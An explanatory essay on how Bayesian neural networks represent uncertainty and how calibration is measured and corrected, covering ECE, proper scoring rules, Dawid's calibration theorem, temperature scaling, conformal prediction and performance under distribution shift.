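# Calibrated uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, and the effect of Gaussian and heavy-tailed predictive distributions

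## What is a Bayesian neural network, and when is its uncertainty calibrated?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, into a prediction using adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training looks for a single good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over settings, with most of the probability on those that fit the training data, and averages the predictions over this distribution. The result is a probability distribution over classes in classification, or over numbers in regression. The network's predictions are calibrated if their probabilities match observed frequencies, so outcomes given a probability of 70 percent should happen about 70 percent of the time.

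Much of the difficulty lies in the tails, the parts of a distribution far from its centre. A Gaussian, or bell curve, gives extreme values very little probability. In the neural-network literature, "heavy-tailed" loosely describes any distribution that gives them more. The term can apply to the distribution of the weights before training, the functions those weights produce, the assumed noise in the data, or the final prediction. Heavy tails in one of these distributions do not guarantee heavy tails in another, so it helps to write each one down separately.

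### From prior to prediction

The prior over weights, $p(w)$, is the distribution the modeller assigns to the weights $w$ before seeing any data. It is very often a Gaussian centred on zero. Each setting of the weights defines one function from inputs to outputs, so the prior over weights and the network's architecture together imply a prior over functions. The likelihood, $p(y \mid x, w)$, is the assumed distribution of the output $y$ given the input $x$ and one setting of the weights. In regression, the likelihood is commonly a Gaussian with mean $\mu_w(x)$ and variance $\sigma_w^2(x)$. A Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, is an alternative.

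Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood with the training data $D$, the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)}{\int p(w')\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w')\,dw'}$$

The predictive distribution for a new input averages the likelihood over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

A toy case shows what the average does. Suppose only three weight settings are possible, A, B and C, with a prior probability of one third each, and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 2. The training data are twice as probable under A as under either B or C, so the posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The likelihood is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere.

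| Setting | Posterior probability | Mean prediction at x = 1 | Mean prediction at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.25 | 2.1 | 9.0 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

At x = 1, among the data, the three bell curves nearly coincide, and their average is a single bell around 2.0 with a standard deviation of just over 0.5. At x = 6, the average has three separate bumps, at 1, 5 and 9, and a standard deviation of about 2.9. Ordinary regularised training would return roughly the MAP estimate, the single setting with the highest posterior density. Here that setting is A, which predicts 5.0 at x = 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as at x = 1.

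Real networks can have the same structure. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) analyzes a regression network whose inner layers can take only a finite list of settings. The network's predictive density is exactly a weighted mixture of Gaussians, one for each setting. If all the settings have equal prior probability, one bump dominates only when its setting explains the data much better than all the others do. The mixture at x = 6 is wide but not heavy-tailed. Above 9, its density falls off as fast as the noise around B, and an outcome of 14 would lie ten standard deviations from the nearest bump.

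### Two kinds of uncertainty

The spread at x = 6 has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right function. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a ruler. Each measurement of a table is noisy, no matter how many times one repeats it. He illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on one cat and a hundred dogs. It has trouble with cats, which more pictures of cats would fix.

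For variances the split is exact. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big(\sigma_w^2(x)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mu_w(x)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where both the expectation and the variance on the right run over the posterior. In the toy case the aleatoric term is 0.25 at both inputs. The epistemic term is 0.005 at x = 1 and 8 at x = 6. If the noise is the same everywhere, as it is here, then all variation in the width of the predictions comes from the epistemic term, a point that *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) makes about its own experiments. A network with a single weight setting has no epistemic term at all. In the words of *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), ordinary training captures "aleatoric but no epistemic uncertainty".

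Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) showed in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* that the distinction matters in practice. For a regression problem whose noise varied with the input, they drew 750 training inputs in three clumps, with few points in between. They measured uncertainty by entropy instead of variance, and calculated the epistemic part as the entropy of the whole prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions from individual settings of the weights. The epistemic part was high where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty did not pick out those regions. They also used each measure to choose which inputs to label next. The epistemic part led to better test predictions than the total on two of three problems, and about the same on the third.

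When a network learns its aleatoric noise level $\sigma_w^2(x)$ from data, the estimate is unsupported where there were no data, and Valdenegro-Toro regards it as valid only inside the training set. Far from the data, a sensible total width has to come mostly from differences between the predictions of different weight settings.

### Four ways to approximate the average

Nobody can compute the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule for a real network, which can have millions of weights. Practitioners instead draw a number of weight settings from the posterior, run the network with each, and collect the outputs, as *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes. They can't draw exactly from the posterior either, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) says the field needs better approximations because of the computation required. Four of these approximations are relevant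 here.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape that is lower where the posterior density is higher. For each sample, the algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows it for a while, applies a test that corrects for numerical errors, and records the resulting position. HMC gives the most accurate samples available, but in its standard form each sample takes many passes through the whole training set.

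Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight, and an optimiser adjusts the means and variances until the approximation is as close to the posterior as the family allows. The predictions don't reflect features of the posterior that the family leaves out, such as correlations between weights or several distinct clusters of good settings.

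The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinarily trained network. It places a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and takes the covariance from the curvature of the log posterior there, so that sharply curved directions get little spread and flat ones get a lot. (It has nothing to do with the Laplace prior, a heavy-tailed distribution over weights.)

A deep ensemble is several copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, whose predictions the user averages with equal weight. The copies are not strictly draws from a posterior, so their average only loosely approximates the integral. The calculation is the same as with posterior draws, however, and Valdenegro-Toro reads the variance of the members' means as epistemic uncertainty. If each member predicts a Gaussian, the ensemble predicts a mixture of Gaussians, which he describes users often replacing with one Gaussian of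 the same mean and variance. This step affects the tails, and in the toy case at x = 6 it would turn three narrow bumps into one broad bell centred on 5.

The choice of approximation can change the estimated uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues repeated their split into epistemic and aleatoric parts with several approximation methods. Their preferred method gave results similar to HMC, but ordinary variational inference did not. A Bayesian network may therefore predict badly because of its prior, its likelihood or the approximation, and a single test score is not enough to determine which.

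### Calibration of class probabilities

For a classifier, confidence usually means the probability of the class it ranks first. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To check this on a finite test set, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

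The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Take 200 predictions that fall into three bins.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
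| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.075. The classifier is overconfident in the top and bottom bins and underconfident in the middle one, but the ECE does not show this.

Most papers report ECE, which has known defects. Opposite errors inside a bin can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.78, and the other half have confidence 0.78 and accuracy 0.72, the measured gap is zero. ECE also depends heavily on the number of bins, according to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026). Small samples inflate it, because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy and so includes chance deviations as error. For ten calibrated predictions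 at confidence 0.8, the accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.13. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) reports that, with little data, a perfectly calibrated model can have a higher measured calibration error than a mediocre one. Small differences in ECE between two methods are therefore unreliable unless the test set is large.

### Calibration of continuous predictions

Calibration in regression is checked with prediction intervals, because predictions can't be counted as right or wrong as they are in classification. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals, so 90 percent intervals should cover 90 percent of outcomes. Valdenegro-Toro describes a regression counterpart of the reliability diagram, which plots observed coverage against stated coverage at a range of levels. He notes that this requires an assumption about the shape of the predictive distribution.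 If the network supplies only a mean and a standard deviation, the user has to assume a distribution, often a Gaussian, to build the intervals. If the assumed shape is wrong, the coverage can be wrong even when the standard deviation is right.

A finer check uses the whole distribution. Let $F$ be the predictive cumulative distribution function, so $F(y)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome at or below $y$. The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome $y$ is $u = F(y)$. If outcomes come from the predicted distributions, a tenth of them fall below the predicted 10 percent point, a fifth below the 20 percent point, and so on, so the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95 is the coverage of the central 90 percent interval.

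The shape of a histogram of PIT values also hints at what is wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, list the usual shapes. A hump in the middle means the predictive distributions are too wide, a U shape often means they are too narrow, and a slope suggests bias.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in some town, and a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives a 90 percent chance on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and it rains on 90 percent and 10 percent of those days, respectively. Both forecasters have an ECE of zero, but the second has greater sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictions are. Unlike calibration,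 sharpness depends only on the predictions and not on the outcomes.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated the continuous version. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number $\mu$ from a standard Gaussian, and then an outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and predicts the Gaussian that the outcome is drawn from. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always predicts the long-run distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The 90 percent intervals covered 90.0 percent of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7 percent for the climatological one, and both PIT histograms were essentially flat. The ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, at 3.29 units wide compared with 4.65. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), two such forecasters differ only in the information they use.

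The simulation also included a worse forecaster, devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. This forecaster sees $\mu$ but randomly distorts every forecast by shifting it up or down half a unit or raising its variance to 1.69. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel, so the PIT histogram again looks flat. Uniform PIT values across all inputs therefore do not show that the predictions are calibrated for any particular group of inputs, which will matter when the inputs of interest are unfamiliar.

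A vague forecast can be calibrated if its intervals match the overall spread of outcomes, as a climatological forecast's do. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, write that a forecast with a huge interval can be perfectly calibrated because the truth will almost always fall inside. That is too loose, since a 90 percent interval that contains every outcome is underconfident. Gneiting and colleagues propose making predictions as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

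### Log loss and CRPS

Proper scoring rules assess calibration and sharpness together. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known. It is proper if predicting the true distribution minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. ECE is not strictly proper, because always predicting the base rate also achieves the best possible value.

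Log loss, or negative log likelihood, is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability or density that the prediction gave to the outcome $y$. It averages 0.61 and 0.33 for the two rain forecasters, so the sharper one has the lower, and therefore better, score. Log loss can also get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues found that the test error of a 110-layer image classifier fell from 29 to 27 percent while the network was overfitting on log loss.

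The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to numerical outcomes. It is the integrated squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the squared error in predicting whether the outcome is at most $z$, added up over all thresholds $z$. It has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the prediction is a single number. It also equals the average distance between a sample from the predictive distribution and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent samples. This makes it easy to estimate from samples, which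 suits Bayesian networks.

Log loss and CRPS are both strictly proper, but they penalize outcomes in the tails very differently. For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation 1, an outcome 2 units from the mean gives a log loss of 2.9 and a CRPS of 1.5. At 6 units, the log loss is 18.9 and the CRPS is 5.4. Log loss grows with the square of the distance from the mean, while CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it, so a few extreme outcomes can decide a comparison under log loss but have little effect under CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A claim that one predictive distribution beats another is therefore incomplete without the name of the score.

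### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these measures average over some collection of test inputs, and a network that is calibrated on one collection may not be calibrated on another. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training inputs. In covariate shift, a milder case, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. For example, a diagnostic model trained on young patients may be used on older ones, in whom the same measurements still indicate the same disease. In a more extreme case, a classifier of handwritten digits may receive a picture of a shoe, which belongs to none of its classes.

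Papers on "robustness" or "OOD performance" may be about any of three tasks. The first is accuracy under shift, or how often the predictions are still right. The second is calibration under shift, or whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) measures these two separately on corrupted and otherwise altered photographs. The third is detection of OOD inputs, which depends on whether some measure of uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. If it is, a user could set a threshold and reject the unfamiliar inputs.

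Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.99 on every sharp photograph and 0.97 on every blurred one, but gets only 60 percent of the blurred ones right. A threshold of 0.98 detects the blurred photographs perfectly, even though the confidence on them is 37 percentage points too high. Conversely, if a shift changes neither accuracy nor confidence, the classifier can stay calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to detect the shift. For the shoe among the digits, calibration in the usual sense has little meaning, because no answer is right and any confidence above zero is too high.

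Detecting OOD inputs with a Bayesian neural network relies on the epistemic term. Ideally, according to *Bayes2IMC* (2024), networks with different sampled weights disagree on OOD inputs and broadly agree on familiar ones, as A, B and C did in the toy case. The predictive integral does not guarantee this. Valdenegro-Toro gives an example of a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. It used dropout, an approximation that takes little compute and switches off random units at prediction time. The network's predictions had very low uncertainty for some of the clothing pictures and high uncertainty for some ordinary digits.

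## Why does a Bayesian neural network need calibrated uncertainty?

People use predicted probabilities to make decisions, and a wrong probability can lead to a bad decision even when the prediction is usually right. Suppose a system makes diagnoses from medical scans and can either act on its diagnosis or ask a human. An error has a loss of 100 and asking has a loss of 1. If the system is right with probability $p$, the expected loss from acting is $100(1-p)$, which is less than 1 only when $p$ is above 0.99, so the system should act when its confidence is above 99 percent and ask otherwise.

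Now suppose its confidence is 99.5 percent on some group of scans, but it gets only 95 percent of them right. Under the rule it acts on all of them. Each action seems to cost 0.5 in expectation and really costs 5, which is five times the price of asking. For 10,000 such scans, and a human who makes no mistakes, the totals are:

| Policy | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act, if 99.5 percent were the true accuracy | 50 | 5,000 |
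| Ask a human every time | 0 | 10,000 |
| Act, at the real accuracy of 95 percent | 500 | 50,000 |

Underconfidence also leads to worse decisions. Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 100, a correct action has no loss, and asking for help has a loss of 1. A system that is 99.9 percent accurate but only 98 percent confident calculates an expected loss of 2 from acting, so it asks for help, even though the true expected loss from acting is 0.1.

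Raising the threshold can compensate for an overconfident network, but choosing the new threshold requires a calibration curve, which would show, for example, that predictions made with 99.5 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time. Calibrated probabilities also let one network serve users with different costs. If asking costs 10 instead of 1, the threshold moves to 90 percent, and nobody has to study the network's errors again. Sharpness matters too, because at the original costs a calibrated system with 95 percent confidence on every scan would always ask.

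### Rare and expensive outcomes

Calibration matters more when most of the expected loss comes from very rare events. For example, a machine might have a minor fault in one run out of ten, with a loss of 1, and a catastrophic fault in one run out of 10,000, with a loss of 100,000. The expected loss per run is 0.1 from minor faults and 10 from catastrophic ones. If a network predicts the right probability for minor faults but one in a million for catastrophic ones, the expected loss computed from its predictions is only 0.2. An operator who relied on those predictions would decline to pay 1 per run to prevent both kinds of fault, and would lose 10.1 per run on average.

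The network's error here is less than 0.0001 in probability, too small to visibly affect ECE or the coverage of a 90 percent interval. Testing may not expose it either, since a test set of 10,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of containing no catastrophic fault.

For a continuous outcome $y$ with loss $L(y)$, the expected loss is

$$\int L(y)\,p(y \mid x, D)\,dy$$

so the tail that matters for the decision is the tail of the predictive distribution. The tails of the prior over weights and of the likelihood matter only through their effect on it. Where $L$ rises steeply, outcomes with very low predicted density can contribute most of the integral, and the density there often comes from the modeller's assumptions because the data contain few such outcomes or none.

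### Calibration when the assumptions are true

A Bayesian's predictions are calibrated on average if the data really come from the assumed prior and likelihood. To see why, imagine many worlds. In each one, chance picks the weights $w$ from the prior, then the training outputs and a new output $y$ from the likelihood. The modeller sees the training data $D$ and the new input $x$, but not $w$. Let $S$ be some event, such as "the top-ranked class is right" or "$y$ falls inside the prediction interval", and let $q$ be its probability under the predictive distribution. The modeller's calculation uses the same distributions as the process that produced the data, so $q$ is also the true probability of $S$ given $x$ and $D$. Among all the worlds with the same $q$,

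$$P(S \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\big(P(S \mid x, D) \mid q\big) = \mathbb{E}(q \mid q) = q$$

The first step uses the law of total expectation, which applies because $q$ depends only on $x$ and $D$. Events with a predicted probability of 80 percent therefore happen 80 percent of the time.

The argument holds for each input separately, as long as the choice of input provides no information about $w$ beyond what is in $D$. An ideal Bayesian network would therefore remain calibrated on average under covariate shift.

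The proof fails if the prior or the likelihood is wrong, because $q$ is then no longer the true probability of $S$ given $x$ and $D$. In the toy case, the prior gave weight settings A, B and C a probability of one third each, and at x = 6 the network gives outcomes below 3 a probability of 25 percent, nearly all of it from C. If C were the right setting in 80 percent of worlds, and A and B in 10 percent each, the correct posterior probability of C after the same data would be 73 percent, and outcomes below 3 would occur 73 percent of the time. The wrong prior would do almost no harm at x = 1, where the settings nearly agree, but a wrong likelihood would do harm even there. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the 90 percent interval at x = 1 would cover only about 59 percent of outcomes, and more training data would not help while the assumed noise level stayed at 0.5.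 A poor approximation to the posterior also breaks the proof, because the network then outputs something other than $q$.

The 25 percent probability of an outcome below 3 at x = 6 is correct only as an average over possible worlds. In worlds where C is right, almost every outcome there is below 3, and in the others almost none is. Someone who tests one trained network on a thousand inputs near x = 6 will therefore find it miscalibrated, even if the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all correct.

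### Dawid's theorem

In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a related result about one long sequence of forecasts. A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain every day, learns what happened, and updates by Bayes' rule. The forecaster is coherent, which means that nobody can combine bets at the forecaster's odds into a sure loss. Coherent probabilities obey the usual laws of probability. A tester then picks days to check, using any rule that relies only on information available before the outcome. The rule might pick days with a forecast near 30 percent, or days that follow a rainy day. Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the chosen days up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the share of those days on which it rained. If the tester goes on picking days forever, the forecaster must give probability one to

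$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

The forecast error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each error has mean zero given everything known the day before. If we divide the $n$th chosen error by $n$ and add up the results, the running total is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. Its variance never exceeds $\tfrac14(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots)$, or about 0.41, so with probability one the total converges to a finite number. A standard lemma then implies that the average of the chosen errors goes to zero.

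The "probability one" is the forecaster's own probability, which troubled Dawid. Suppose that year after year, 80 percent of daily maximum temperatures exceed the forecaster's medians. A coherent forecaster must regard this as impossible in the long run. The forecaster also cannot coherently use the bad record to correct later forecasts, because each forecast was already supposed to take the record into account. Dawid favoured a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not give probability zero to something that might happen. Miscalibration might happen, so coherence conflicts with this rule, and Dawid wrote that the conflict shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

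However, he thought the dilemma harmless for a constructed statistical system, and gave the example of a diagnostic program tuned on one set of patients and applied to others. Its users never regarded it as infallible, so they can modify or discard it when its predictions are wrong. A Bayesian neural network is such a system, and its users can correct its probabilities without paradox.

Dawid also described the forecaster's confidence as justified if the model contains the true process, the prior does not rule that process out, and the data can identify it. The forecasts then approach the true probabilities and are in fact calibrated. A wrong model can still pass a simple check. For example, if a forecaster treats days as independent when rain tends to follow rain, the forecasts settle at the overall frequency of rain. They look calibrated over all days but are too low for days that follow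 a rainy day.

The theorem relies on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the conditions under which a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. A Bayesian who knows the outcomes of all previous events always expects this, but one who doesn't know them expects it only under further conditions. A network whose weights stay fixed after training, like the one tested a thousand times near x = 6, gets no such feedback.

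### Is the certainty a defect?

Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could be calibrated on every possible sequence, but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) ruled it out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. An adversary who controls the weather and knows the forecasts can make it rain with probability 80 percent when the forecast is 30 percent, and with probability 10 percent when the forecast is 90 percent. Any rule that always picks a chance different from the forecast makes the forecasts miscalibrated, so every prior is miscalibrated on some process.

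*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) argues that such processes are typical, using a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days. On each turn, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, and continues until the average gap between outcome and forecast reaches 0.25 on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days. Whatever the first player does, the gap reaches 0.25 again on each of the second player's turns, so the forecaster is never calibrated. Because the second player has this winning strategy, the sequences on which the forecaster succeeds form a "meagre" set, a standard topological notion of a negligibly small set.

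In a companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), Belot (2013) turned this into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. The objection is that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed at tasks where failure is typical, and that the theory doesn't allow them to be reasonably modest.

One reply comes from Joseph Kadane, who, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, found it reasonable to expect calibration in the infinite long run. He added that no finite record determines what happens in the limit, and that nobody could write down beliefs about all possible future evidence, as the theorem requires. Another reply is that topology is not a guide to probability. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, give the example of a fair coin. The share of heads approaches one half with probability one, yet the sequences in which it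 does so form a meagre set. They point out, though, that Belot's argument requires only that modesty be permissible, not that it be compulsory.

They instead defend a reply from *Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015), which is to give up countable additivity. This is the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian may give some positive probability to never converging on the truth. It is less clear that a Bayesian can then also be modest about calibration, because Dawid believed that his general conclusion, suitably interpreted, would still hold without the rule.

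According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be almost surely calibrated, even without knowing anything about meteorology. The adversary who chooses the weather must do so without seeing the random choice.

Scans and photographs do not change in response to a network's forecasts, and Belot accepts that his theorem poses no special problem for a pragmatic statistician. But a posterior's implied certainty that it is calibrated is not evidence of calibration, so someone has to compare the network's predictions with outcomes that were not used in training.

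### Temperature scaling

If that comparison shows poor calibration, the easiest remedy is to correct the probabilities without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues popularized this approach in 2017. The image and text classifiers they tested typically had an ECE between 4 and 10 percent. It tended to be higher in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They recommended temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number.

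The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0, the ordinary probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ changes the probabilities to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. To choose $T$, one runs the trained network on held-out labelled examples and picks the value with the lowest log loss. The network then divides its logits by this value for every input. On a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, this procedure lowered ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, and the search for $T$ took a fraction of a second.

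Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. They also show that, at the best $T$, the average log loss on held-out examples equals the log loss that the corrected probabilities imply.

Temperature scaling never changes which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same, but it does not guarantee calibration. Even with unlimited held-out data, it finds only the best single $T$, which is a compromise if the network is overconfident on cats and underconfident on dogs. With a small held-out sample, the network may make no errors. The log loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and in that limit the rescaled network puts all its probability on one class for every input. Mattei and Loureiro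 suggest preventing this by forbidding values of $T$ below 1.

### Newer corrections and the CalArena benchmark

Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternative corrections. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 1,791 pairs of a dataset and a trained model. The datasets contained tables or images, and the models ranged from logistic regression to recent neural networks. For each pair, the study fitted every correction on validation predictions and scored it on test predictions.

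Their main measure was the improvement in Brier score, a proper scoring rule that measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. A correction that uses only a model's probabilities cannot make the model better at telling classes apart, so a lower Brier score after correction must come from better calibration. The measure also penalizes corrections that discard information, such as replacing every prediction with the overall class frequencies.

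They summarised each method's results as a win rate, the average share of competing methods it beats. The uncorrected model was one of the methods compared.

| Task | Uncorrected model | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, two classes, older models | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Tables, two classes, recent models | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| Images, two classes | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| Images, several classes | below 0.2 | close to 0.95 |

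Correcting the probabilities clearly helped image networks but did little for older models on tabular data, where no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities unchanged. The results for two-class image tasks are less certain because they come from only 13 experiments.

Smooth corrections outperformed binning, which sorts predictions into bins and assigns each bin one probability. Binning did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse, another reason to distrust rankings by ECE. For problems with more than two classes, the best method on average was structured matrix scaling, which replaces temperature scaling's single $T$ with a matrix of adjustable numbers and penalizes large departures more heavily when data are scarce. The penalty is essential, because matrix scaling without it barely improved on temperature scaling in the benchmark, and in the 2017 experiments of Guo and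 colleagues it raised the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 25.5 percent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities as they are and puts a set of possible answers around each prediction. Its usual form, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an outcome fits a prediction. In regression this can be the distance between the outcome and the predicted mean, and in classification one minus the probability of the true class.
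2. Compute the score for $n$ held-out examples.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $c$.
4. For a new input, return every outcome whose score would be at most $c$.

With 99 held-out examples and a miss rate of 10 percent, $c$ is the 90th smallest score. If the held-out and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than $c$, in which case the set contains the true answer. This guarantee holds for any network and any number of examples, although a bad network produces wide sets.

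The coverage is an average over inputs. Suppose eight ninths of patients have a common condition and the rest have a rare one. If the sets cover 95 percent of the first group and only half of the second, overall coverage is still 90 percent. The method is also of limited use for rare disasters. A miss rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 held-out examples, because with fewer the position in step 3 does not exist and the only set that guarantees this rate contains every possible outcome. The expected loss also depends on how bad the outcomes outside the set are likely to be, which a conformal set does not measure.

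### Why keep a distribution over weights?

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction take little compute and work with any trained network. If future inputs resemble the held-out examples, there may be little reason to use a method that takes more. However, both methods use errors on the held-out examples to set a correction, which they then apply to every input. Under shift, a temperature that was right for the old inputs can be wrong for the new ones, and a new example's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores. Under covariate shift, reweighting the held-out scores can restore the conformal guarantee if one knows how the frequency of each kind of input has changed, but it cannot help with kinds of input that are missing from the held-out set.

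The toy case shows how a distribution over weights can help on inputs far from the held-out data. If an ordinary network used setting A, its standard deviation of 0.5 would be about right on held-out examples between 0 and 2, so a correction based on them would change nothing. At x = 6, a conformal 90 percent interval around A's prediction would run from about 4.2 to 5.8, and it would miss nearly every outcome if B or C were the right setting. The Bayesian average widens there to a standard deviation of 2.9, even though nobody has measured errors on similar inputs.

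*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real networks benefit in this way. It compared ordinary classifiers, temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. For photographs, it used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. All the methods had similarly low ECE when the distortion was slight, but the ECE of temperature scaling rose sharply as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling remained better than no correction, but dropout and ensembles tended to do better, and ensembles did best under heavy distortion. Networks with twice as many filters showed no such gain, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their size. Ensembles of five networks were enough to get most of that advantage.

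On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal test images but by far the best Brier score when the images were heavily rotated or shifted. Calibration on familiar inputs therefore poorly predicted how methods ranked on unfamiliar ones.

The evidence for weight uncertainty is mixed. Most of the methods were highly confident when digit classifiers received pictures that were not digits. When classifiers of animals and vehicles received house numbers, temperature scaling produced the most uncertain predictions of any method. Ensembles performed best most consistently but are only loosely Bayesian, so these experiments support averaging over several different networks more strongly than they support any particular posterior. Accurate sampling from the posterior can even make predictions worse under some shifts.

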